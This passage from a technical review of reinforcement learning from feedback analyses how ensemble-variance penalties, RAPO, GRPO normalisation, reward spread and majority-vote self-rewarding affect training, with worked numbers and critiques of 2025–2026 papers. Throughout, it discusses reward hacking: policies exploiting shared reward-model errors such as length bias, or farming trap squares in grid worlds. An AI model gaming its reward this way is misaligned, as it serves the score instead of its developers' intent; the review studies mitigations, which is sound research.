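Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Taking logarithms gives ln(Q/p) = −r/β − ln C, so the adversary's cost β · KL(Q ‖ p) equals −E_Q[r] − β ln C. The expected rewards cancel when this is added to E_Q[r], leaving

penalised reward = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

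For the lively answer at β = 1, the adversary puts 99% of the probability on a reward of −4, which lowers the expected reward to −3.94. The adversary's penalty for changing the probabilities adds back 1.54, so the penalised reward is −3.94 + 1.54 = −2.4.

When β is very large, changing p costs too much to be worthwhile, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free and the formula gives the minimum. In between, it expands into

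μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ the third central moment, which is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The variance rule is then exact, with λ = 1/(2β).

This ties the penalty to a number the developer has already chosen. At β = 0.1, λ should be 5. Banerjee and colleagues instead use λ = 0.1, which they describe as the best setting in Coste's experiments. The formula would give that value only at β = 5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. They set the adversary's β equal to the policy's KL coefficient for simplicity, but note that the two can differ.

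The variance rule can be inaccurate when the scores are far from normally distributed. At β = 0.5, the exact penalised reward of the lively answer is −3.2, but the mean minus σ²/(2β) is −5.6. No weighted average of the ten scores can be below −4, so part of the variance rule's penalty is approximation error. As a result, the lively answer appears about once in 200,000 responses under the variance rule, compared with once in 1,600 under the exact formula. The two agree at β = 1 only by coincidence, because of these particular scores.

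Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. At small β, the exact formula depends almost entirely on the lowest score, which a small ensemble estimates poorly. A developer who follows their advice can avoid impossible values by never letting the penalised reward fall below the ensemble's minimum.

### The same variance can raise the reward

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version. They treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal", average it over the possible rewards, and apply Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior. The result is

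optimistic reward = β ln E_p[exp(r/β)],

which for a normal distribution equals μ + σ²/(2β). The lively answer's reward at β = 1 becomes 1.78, and its share of responses rises to 78%.

With any one of the reward models used alone, the optimal policy would multiply the reference probability of a response by exp(r/β). For the lively answer, this multiplier is 7.4 for eight models and 0.018 for two. The optimistic reward uses the arithmetic mean of these multipliers, 5.9. The mean reward uses their geometric mean, 2.2, and the penalised reward uses their harmonic mean, 0.09.

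The variance is the same in all three cases, so a developer cannot decide from it alone whether to add, ignore or subtract it. Subtracting it is a precaution against reward hacking. The optimistic version follows from Bayes' rule if one accepts the assumption about optimality and is not concerned about reward hacking. Hahami and colleagues give no experiments that compare the two in training.

### When the ten scores come from people

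Now suppose the same ten scores come from annotators. Eight like the lively answer and two strongly dislike it. The formula still gives it −2.4 and the dull answer 0.5, so training almost eliminates an answer that 80% of the annotators prefer and that has the higher average rating.

The calculation is the same, but the variance now measures disagreement between people rather than ignorance, so more data would not remove it. Surveying 1,000 people who split the same way would reduce the standard error of the average rating from 0.8 to about 0.08, but the penalised reward would still be −2.4.

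Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply the formula to disagreement between people on purpose. Their method chooses among responses that a model has already generated, without retraining it. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger value means more caution.) They distinguish the formula from a lower confidence bound on average satisfaction, which subtracts a multiple of

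σ · √(ln(K/δ)/n),

where n is the number of ratings per response, K the number of candidate responses and δ the permitted chance of error. That penalty shrinks as ratings accumulate. The penalty in the exponential formula does not, because it expresses an aversion to outcomes that some people dislike.

On alignment benchmarks, the method reduced disagreement and improved the worst outcomes while average quality stayed competitive. In normal use, a system rarely has several human ratings of each candidate, so Zou and colleagues instead use the variation in a reward model's scores under small perturbations. They check this substitute against held-out human disagreement. The check matters because a reward model can be unstable on a response that people agree on.

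Whether the penalty is desirable depends on what the low ratings mean. If a rating of −4 means an answer humiliated someone, a developer may reasonably choose the dull answer. If it means two people dislike jokes, the penalty gives a small group a near-veto over a matter of taste.

The penalty also doesn't reliably protect minorities. In the earlier Pell Grant example, including the information about aid makes an answer 1.2 units more useful on average, but its penalised reward at β = 1, relative to leaving it out, is −0.78. This is because the formula gives most weight to the people who are worse off under a response, and here they are the majority, even though they lose very little.

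Penalising disagreement helped in one experiment. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements described earlier. When responses were compared by average score, a model that predicted a full distribution of scores preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt in 32.1% of pairs. A risk-averse comparison, which penalised spread-out distributions, reduced this to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs and had an accuracy of 68.2% on helpfulness.

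The penalty worked because the source of the disagreement was known. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so a wide distribution of rewards was a sign of harm. If annotators had disagreed about humour or length, the same penalty would have suppressed one style of writing.

### Dividing by the variance

Subtracting the variance from the reward treats an uncertain response as a bad one, whereas Banerjee and colleagues treat an uncertain score as weak evidence. They want to minimise degradation risk, the chance that an update leaves the policy worse than before.

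Suppose an update changes the probability of each response y by d(y), and that the errors in the scores are independent and normal with variance σ²(y). The estimated gain is Σ d(y)R(y). Its mean is Σ d(y)r\*(y), where r\* is the true reward, and its variance is Σ d(y)²σ²(y). The chance that the estimate has the wrong sign depends only on the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. That ratio is highest when d(y) is proportional to (r\*(y) − c)/σ²(y), where the constant c makes the changes in probability add up to zero. The true reward is unknown, so their method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), uses the estimated one and trains on

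S(y) = (R(y) − c) / σ²(y).

Here c is the average reward for the prompt, weighted by 1/σ²(y). The next table compares this with subtraction at λ = 1.

| Response | Score | Variance | Score − variance | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.36 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.82 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −2.18 |

Subtraction makes A the least favoured response, although its score gives no reason to think it is worse than C. RAPO makes B more likely and C less likely because their scores are reliable, but it has only a small effect on A.

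Banerjee and colleagues prove that weighting by the inverse variance gives the lowest degradation risk if the errors are normal, their variances are known and the update is small enough that no response's probability reaches zero. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 options, this weighting had a risk of 5–7%, compared with 16–19% for a method that ignored variance. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from the reward gave 17–20%, and subtracting the whole variance gave 20–33%.

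The simulations are unfavourable to subtraction because they draw each option's variance at random. The variance therefore contains no information about the option's quality, and subtracting it steers the policy by an irrelevant number. Subtraction would be better justified in language-model training, where uncertain responses may be overrated more often than others because the policy has searched for high scores.

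In the language-model experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B with twenty reward heads (separate output layers on one language model). Each run used one head as the reward and the other nineteen to estimate its variance. A separate reward model trained on human preferences stood in for the true reward. The table gives the share of runs that ended no better than the starting policy, at the tightest and loosest limits on KL divergence.

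| Training signal | Pythia, KL ≤ 0.5 | Pythia, KL ≤ 8 | Qwen, KL ≤ 0.5 | Qwen, KL ≤ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Score − 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| RAPO | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

The small variance penalty made almost no difference, while RAPO's advantage on Qwen was very large. Theory explains only part of that advantage. The researchers also solved the problem exactly, instead of training a policy, for 512 prompts with 16 sampled responses each. With a uniform reference policy, the best weighting reduced the risk from 29.2% to 23.5%, a much smaller gain than RAPO's. Variances differed less among these real responses than in the simulations, so the method had less to exploit.

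Other features of the training comparison may have favoured RAPO. The researchers judged each run at its last checkpoint within the KL limit, so policies in the same column had not necessarily moved equally far. No run used the average of the heads, the simplest ensemble rule. The individual heads predicted human preferences correctly in only 58.6% of held-out pairs. The number of Qwen runs is unclear because the paper gives 20 in its text and up to 69 in a table.

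Raw scores from different reward models include arbitrary offsets, which made up most of the variance between models on reasoning prompts in the earlier experiment with ten models. If the offsets add the same amount to the variance of every response, that amount cancels out in methods that subtract the variance, but in methods that divide by it, it enlarges every denominator and hides real differences in reliability. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before calculating the variance removes the offsets.

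### Combining disagreement with ensemble variance

An earlier version of *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) obtained some of its variances by prompting a language model to represent a diverse population and rate the aesthetic value of a text. The model was told to return a range of scores, and to make it wider if people would disagree strongly. The researchers treated the reward as a random draw from that range, with variance (b − a)²/12 for a range from a to b. A text rated 20–80 therefore had a variance of 300 and one rated 45–55 a variance of 8.3, so training held the policy closer to the reference model on the first text.

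This penalty treats differences in taste as error. The variance-aware policies had more consistent rewards than ordinary ones, but the researchers had defined the true reward as the midpoint of the range. They therefore assumed that disagreement was noise around a correct value, so their test could not show whether it was.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines both quantities explicitly. It divides an estimated value μ by a factor that grows with the standard deviation of an ensemble, σ_m, and that of the annotators' ratings, σ_h:

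adjusted value = μ / (1 + λ(a·σ_m + b·σ_h)).

If all the weights are 1 and ten annotators rate the lively answer as before, its value falls from 0.8 to 0.23, below the dull answer's 0.5. The same scores from ten reward models would reduce the value by the same amount. The formula therefore treats a lack of data the same as a settled difference of opinion.

The adjustment also raises negative values. A value of −4 with a combined uncertainty of 1 becomes −2, so uncertainty improves the rating of a bad action. The paper proves that uncertainty lowers the adjusted value only when μ is positive. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so adding a constant to all its scores could reverse the effect. RAPO avoids this problem by subtracting a weighted average before it divides.

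The evidence for the method comes from simple grid worlds and simulated robots with synthetic annotators. In the largest grid, an agent could repeatedly collect points from "trap" squares instead of going to its goal. Over the last 100 episodes, the method cut trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274, but the mean reward per episode fell from 166 to 1.2. The paper describes the low reward as intentional, because the agent avoids the traps. But at 4 points per visit, 274 visits would bring in about 11 points per episode, and reaching the goal would add 10. A mean of 1.2 suggests that the agent rarely reached the goal, so it may have learned to avoid the task as well as the traps.

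### Which estimate of uncertainty to use

All these rules need an uncertainty estimate that is higher when the reward model is more likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to produce one:

- An ensemble of small neural networks that all read the same frozen language model.
- An ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the language model's layers.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which scores a response repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the network.
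- A Bayesian linear head, a single output layer with a probability distribution over its weights.

The Bayesian head calculates a response's uncertainty as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the language model's numerical representation of the response and H summarises the differences between preferred and rejected responses in the training data. This uncertainty is high when z points in a direction that few training comparisons covered.

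The researchers trained each type on up to three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. They called a prediction confident if the score intervals of the two responses did not overlap, and ranked methods by a metric that favours confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on the UltraFeedback dataset.

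The starting model mattered more than the estimator. Methods that rely on a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been fine-tuned to predict preferences. Larger models also helped, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. A developer with a generic language model may therefore gain more from replacing it than from adding ensemble members.

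All four methods had a calibration error below 0.1 for predicted preferences and below 0.01 for the upper and lower bounds. The measure used for the bounds penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so overly wide intervals can also score well. The study trained no policies, so its results don't show which estimator would best prevent reward hacking. RewardBench contains fixed pairs of responses, and training will push a policy towards responses unlike them.

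### Small ensembles

A variance calculated from a few scores is itself very uncertain. For normally distributed scores, its relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of models. This is 100% for three models, 71% for five and 32% for twenty.

A small ensemble can also contain no model that gives the less common score. Suppose each newly trained reward model has a 20% chance of detecting the error in the lively answer. The chance that no model detects it is 33% for an ensemble of five and 11% for an ensemble of ten. When that happens, every model gives the answer a 2, the variance is zero, and neither the minimum nor the exponential formula imposes any penalty.

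Banerjee and colleagues used a simulation to measure how poor variance estimates affect their method. With exact variances, the method had a degradation risk of 0.8%. The risk rose to 2.3% with variances estimated from five models and to 5.2% with three, higher than the 3.4% risk from ignoring variance.

The method was more robust in the Qwen experiment, where its risk with five models was 14–22%, still far below that of ordinary training. However, the risk of ordinary training also rose, from 28–64% in the comparison with twenty models to 48–74% in the comparison with five. Ordinary training doesn't use the variance, so something other than the quality of the variance estimate must have changed between the comparisons.

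### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members differ. If annotators preferred long answers, every reward model trained on their choices may overrate length. The models will then give a padded answer similar, inflated rewards, and every rule will leave the inflation in place. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues that found ensembles useful against reward hacking but noted that their members can share failures. Taking the minimum reward could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

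Adding more models to the ensemble doesn't solve this. In the example of 100 equally good responses, if half the variance of each score's error is common to all the models, a single model overrates the top-scoring response by 2.5 points, an average of ten models by 1.9, and an average of infinitely many by 1.8.

Ensembles that take little compute to train are especially likely to share errors. The ten models that Banerjee and colleagues compared were linear heads on one frozen language model, with 20,480 trainable weights in total. If that language model represents two responses identically, each head gives both the same score. Training the members on different samples of the data, or from different language models, means their scores can differ more, but it does not help with a bias that is present throughout the data.

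Another approach is to penalise unusual text instead of disagreement between reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a learned estimate of uncertainty from each response's reward, then chooses the response with the highest remaining score. The estimate is small for responses that are typical of the policy and large for atypical ones. This can catch a strange response that every reward model overrates. It relies on the reward being accurate for typical responses, so it would miss an error that affects them, such as a general preference for length. It may also penalise a response for being unusually good.

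### Can caution make later reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, challenge the assumption that a cautious start makes later training safer. They trained Qwen3-14B on fixed preference data with direct preference optimisation, using three KL coefficients of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379 (from least to most cautious). They then trained each policy further against the average score of three reward models, and used accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward.

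Their measure of reward hacking adds up the periods in which the reward model's score, relative to its starting value, exceeded the true reward. As the coefficient increased, this measure rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, and average disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that cautious training narrows the range of a policy's responses and makes the policy easier to push towards the reward models' errors.

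The evidence for this is weak. Three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The reward models' score was below the true reward for most of the training, and the measure ignores those periods. The same coefficient also set the strength of the KL penalty in the later training, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of a cautious start.

The proposed explanation fits the results poorly. The three starting policies had almost the same entropy (0.81 to 0.82), and the more cautious policies gave responses closer to the reward models' training data, not further from it. The paper's proposition is that entropy falls as the KL coefficient rises, but the proof in its appendix leads to the opposite conclusion.

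Sahoo and colleagues tested a different kind of caution from the one in the ensemble rules. They varied how close a policy stayed to its reference model, but never subtracted the reward models' disagreement from the reward. Even if their result were firmly established, it would not show whether subtracting the disagreement would have reduced the hacking or made it worse.

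## The spread of rewards across a model's own responses

Suppose a developer arranges reward scores in a grid, with a row for each response to a prompt and a column for each reward model. Ensemble variance is the variance along a row, and reward spread is the variance down a column. If three reward models all give response A a score of 3 and response B a score of 1, the ensemble variance is zero and the spread is large. If the first model gives both responses a 1, the second gives both a 2 and the third gives both a 3, the ensemble variance is large, but the spread is zero because no model prefers either response.

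A policy-gradient update depends on each response's advantage, its reward minus the prompt's average, so the reward adds nothing to the update when all the responses to a prompt score the same. A small spread limits the update too. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove that

length of the reward's gradient ≤ √(reward spread) × √E[‖∇ log π(y | x)‖²],

where π is the policy. Reward spread also differs from the variance of gradient estimates, which is the sampling noise that comes from using only a few responses. Developers usually want to reduce that noise, but if they remove the reward spread, there is nothing left to learn from.

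### Accurate reward models with little spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this limit into a minimum training time. For the average true reward to rise by a fixed amount, training must last at least

constant × (average reward spread)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and uses the starting policy's responses. Cutting the spread by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times longer. The proof shows that a small spread shrinks the higher derivatives of the objective along with the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

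An accurate reward model can still give a policy's responses nearly equal rewards, because accuracy depends only on ranking. A reward model that gives a policy's three usual responses 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 may rank them perfectly, but the spread, measured as variance, is below one millionth. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. A model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve the policy much faster if it gives one excellent response a far higher reward than the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since a high reward for an excellent response creates spread only if the policy sometimes produces that response.

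To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, all normalised to the same scale. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. The table shows four of the reward models, with accuracy measured on the starting policy's own responses.

| Training signal | Reward spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
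| Reward model trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with the gaps compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned reward models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

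After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward spread and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of spread and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation with accuracy is partly because the researchers built one of the models to be accurate with little spread. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the largest spread produced the largest gain in its own score for every starting policy, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Spread affects how fast the policy changes, while accuracy affects whether the change is an improvement. If a developer only uses the reward model to pick the best of several finished responses, spread is irrelevant and a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

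### How GRPO rescales the spread

Part of the spread is a matter of units, since multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training reasoning models, removes the units separately for each prompt. It samples a group of G responses and gives each one the advantage

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

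This normalization discards information about the size of the differences between scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference remains. Scores of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do scores of 0.51 and 0.50.

Many reasoning tasks use rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a fraction p of the responses pass, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). The strength of a prompt's effect on the policy is the share of passes, p, times the advantage of each pass. This is p(1 − p) without the division by the standard deviation and √(p(1 − p)) with it. The total push away from failures is equally strong.

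| Pass rate | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Strength without division | Strength with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version for groups of any size. If k of G responses pass, the update is √(k(G − k))/G times a direction pointing from the failures to the passes. They use this result to compare two popular variants. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while DAPO does but replaces groups whose responses all pass or all fail.

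### Do extreme or middling prompts dominate?

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, GRPO's formula "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided". Bay and Yearick conclude that an evenly split group teaches the most. The table shows that both claims can be right. The division triples the effect of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 but only doubles that of a prompt at 0.5, so it shifts weight towards extreme prompts. The prompt at 0.5 still has the larger effect, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

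The guide is wrong to add that advantages are systematically larger on extreme prompts. In a group of eight responses with one pass, the pass has an advantage of 2.65, but each of the seven failures has an advantage of only −0.38. The average absolute advantage is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the shift on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. For very large groups, the division raises the share of the total gradient that comes from prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share from prompts with pass rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the share from the extreme prompts rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because the responses in a small group on such prompts often all pass or all fail.

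If the model passes a problem with probability p, the chance that all G responses in a group get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is 43% at a pass rate of 0.1 and under 1% at a pass rate of 0.5. Across Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. Larger groups make this less likely, but the model always or never solved 11.2% of the problems, and on those no group size produced different rewards.

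The goal determines whether the extra weight on extreme prompts is desirable. In the simulation, GRPO raised the hardest quarter of prompts to an average pass rate of 0.99, and Dr. GRPO raised them to 0.88. Part of that gap may come from training speed, because removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, at least halves each step at a given learning rate. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so progress on one could not help or hurt another the way it would in a language model.

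Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of rewards across a wider set of responses, which preserves differences in spread between prompts. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) compares each reward with the past rewards of users with similar preferences. On a task of predicting which of four films a user would watch next, this raised accuracy from 63.79% to 65.77%. The method changes both the average that GRPO subtracts and the divisor, so either change could explain the gain.

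### Are group-relative advantages biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that GRPO gives too little credit for passes on hard prompts and penalises failures on easy prompts too lightly. They compare each advantage, before it is divided by the group's standard deviation, with the one that the policy's exact pass rate would give. They count only groups that contain both passes and failures. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 and a group of eight, a pass should earn 0.90 but earns 0.79 on average. The division doesn't remove the bias.

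The practical importance of this result is doubtful. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each response's reward, and because that mean includes the response's own reward, every advantage shrinks to 7/8 of an unbiased estimate. This shrinkage explains the whole drop from 0.90 to 0.79, and the advantage of a passing response at a pass rate of 0.5 shrinks by nearly the same proportion. Bay and Yearick note that the learning rate can offset this constant factor.

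The difference between hard and easy prompts comes from leaving out silent groups. On the hard prompt, failures in mixed groups have an average advantage of −0.17 instead of the correct −0.10. Including the silent groups, whose advantages are zero, brings the average to −0.09, again 7/8 of the correct value. Yang and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased over all groups. They report that reweighting advantages by difficulty improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, but the improvement may come from the extra emphasis on hard prompts rather than from correcting a bias.

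### Treating spread as doubt

A developer who sees widely varying rewards might conclude that the policy is unsure and that training should be cautious. Subtracting a penalty for the group's spread from every reward would have no effect, because it lowers them all by the same amount. The mistake changes training when the developer drops prompts with a high spread or shrinks their updates.

Suppose the developer multiplies each prompt's update by 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for a unanimous group and 0 for an even split. Without GRPO's division, the strength of a prompt with p = 0.5 falls from 0.25 to 0. A prompt with p = 0.01 keeps almost all of its strength, but that strength was only 0.0099. Training then concentrates on prompts that the policy almost always passes or almost always fails, and the policy learns little from either.

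Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, report success with a related idea. Their method shrinks the updates for prompts on which the policy's answers have high semantic entropy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 56.6%, compared with 51.4% for Dr. GRPO. This is weak evidence for caution about reward spread, for three reasons:

- The penalty was tiny. The best weight was 0.02, so if the reduction is linear and the entropy stays within its stated maximum, no update shrinks by more than 2%.
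- The 56.6% is the best result, and three runs averaged 54.7%. The best run also trained for 928 steps, compared with 400 for Dr. GRPO. At 384 steps, the method was ahead on one of the two benchmarks reported and behind on the other.
- Semantic entropy and reward spread can disagree. Six different wrong answers have the highest possible entropy for six samples, but no reward spread.

### Separating quality from scoring noise

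The opposite mistake is to treat all spread as information. A score reflects the quality of a response plus an error in the scoring. If the two are unrelated,

observed spread = variance of quality + variance of noise.

The next table shows three prompts with invented figures.

| Prompt | Variance of quality | Variance of noise | Observed spread | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10% |
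| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |
| C | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 90% |

A developer who selects prompts by observed spread would rate A and C equally, although C's spread is mostly noise. GRPO's division causes a different problem by scaling every prompt's advantages to a variance of 1. This raises the variance due to noise from 0.04 to 0.80 for B, but only to 0.10 for A.

Scoring each response twice can separate the two parts if the errors are independent. The covariance between the first and second scores across the responses estimates the variance of quality, and the rest of the spread is noise. Many reward models always give the same text the same score, so the developer would need a second reward model or slightly reworded responses. As with an ensemble, this method misses any error that both scorings share, and it counts that error as quality.

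Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use the same split to explain when GRPO's division does harm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary user requests with a learned reward model. Leaving out the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and on a creative-writing test from 61.1% to 68.1%. Leaving it out made little difference in mathematics, where an exact checker gave the rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where the division magnifies tiny score differences between similar images and leads to reward hacking. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that when the task is to forecast chance events, whose outcomes are noisy, the division pushes the policy towards overconfident forecasts, while subtracting the mean alone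 is approximately unbiased.

Small bonuses can also dominate an update. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt fail, but one earns 0.01 for good formatting. After division by the group's standard deviation, that response has an advantage of about 2.6, nearly as much as the only correct answer in a group would get. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in groups where every attempt fails. Capping bonuses doesn't prevent it, because the division scales rewards relative to their spread within the group, even when that spread is tiny.

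The choice of human reference answer can also add noise. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, books and music using requests from Reddit. The standard method compares all the model's lists with one randomly chosen user's reply, which turns legitimate differences in taste into noise. On the film data, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Giving credit for any title that any user had suggested let the models reach the same validation score with 25% to 53% as many training steps.

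Adding artificial failures to widen the spread of rewards doesn't help either. Adding one to a group of eight correct answers raises each correct answer's advantage from 0 to 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) found that larger advantages of this kind did not improve performance.

### Low-spread prompts in agent training

*RAGEN-2* studies reward spread in agents that act over several turns. Wang and colleagues describe a failure they call template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning varies between attempts at the same prompt but hardly depends on the prompt. They attribute this to the KL penalty and entropy bonus in the training objective. When they sorted prompts by reward spread, the gradient from the reward grew with the spread, while the gradient from these two terms stayed about the same. The two terms therefore dominate the update on low-spread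 prompts, and neither trains the agent to respond to the details of the prompt.

In the most direct test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in four runs. At each step, they ranked the prompts by reward spread, and each run used only one quarter of them.

| Prompts used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest spread | 21.1% |
| Second quarter | 19.5% |
| Third quarter | 10.7% |
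| Lowest spread | 11.0% |

A developer who dropped high-spread prompts as "uncertain" would be left with the last two rows. The researchers instead keep the highest-spread prompts in each batch until they account for a set share of the batch's total spread, such as 90%. With PPO, another policy-gradient method, this raised the average best success rate across four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, where success rose from 12.9% to 28.9%.

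The filter was less reliable on FrozenLake, a navigation task in which the agent sometimes slips at random. With GRPO, it lowered the success rate by 3.0 points in one comparison and by 5.0 in another. When the researchers varied the randomness, the filter clearly helped at levels up to 50%, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. Two equally good attempts can earn different rewards if the agent slips in one of them, so at high randomness much of the spread was noise, as with prompt C.

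The theory behind the filter has the same blind spot. Wang and colleagues prove that the signal-to-noise ratio of a prompt's gradient is at most

√G × √(observed spread) / (standard deviation of the noise).

If all the spread is noise, the last two factors cancel and the bound is √G, or 4 for a group of 16, even though the true ratio is zero. The proof also works with the variance of quality in place of the observed spread, and that version of the bound correctly falls to zero.

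## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

A developer who has neither correct answers nor a reward model can compute a reward from the policy's own samples. The policy answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, using self-consistency in place of correctness.

### What agreement estimates

Self-consistency measures how concentrated the policy's answers are. If a policy gives one answer 60% of the time, drawing more samples makes the estimate of that 60% more precise but adds no evidence about whether the answer is right.

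*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) splits the error of a majority vote into two parts. The policy's most probable answer may be wrong, or a limited sample may favour a less probable one. Taking more samples reduces the second kind of error, but it makes the vote more likely to be wrong when the most probable answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the policy picks the right one 60% of the time, the vote is right 79% of the time with 15 samples and about 95% with 65. If the policy picks the right one only 40% of the time, the vote is right 21% of the time with 15 samples and about 5% with 65.

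Agreement matches correctness on questions where the policy's most common answer is right. Without outside information, a developer can't tell these questions from those where that answer is wrong.

### A majority-vote update

Suppose a policy answers a question 16 times. Ten samples give the same wrong answer, five give the right one, and one gives another wrong answer. The vote gives each of the ten a reward of 1 and each of the other six a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.625.

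| Answer | Samples | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular wrong answer | 10 | +0.375 | −0.3125 |
| Right answer | 5 | −0.625 | +0.6875 |
| Other wrong answer | 1 | −0.625 | −0.3125 |

The update makes the popular wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely, so the next group of samples will probably contain more votes for the wrong answer. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge the advantages without changing their signs.

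He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the majority answer's odds grow by a factor of exp(1/β) at the optimum of each round, provided that the majority answer never changes and each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model. With β = 1, the wrong answer's share in the example would rise from 62.5% to 82%, 92% and then 97% over three rounds, while the right answer's share would fall from 31% to 2%. About two-thirds of groups of 16 would then contain no right answer.

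A fixed reference model would stop the wrong answer at 82%, but only because β is so large here. At β = 0.001, which some experiments use, the penalty would hardly restrain it.

### Evidence that voting works

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) popularized this method as test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL*. They trained models on a benchmark's questions without using its answers. For each question, they took 64 samples for the vote and used 32 of them for the update. The table shows single-answer accuracy before and after training on two mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

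| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
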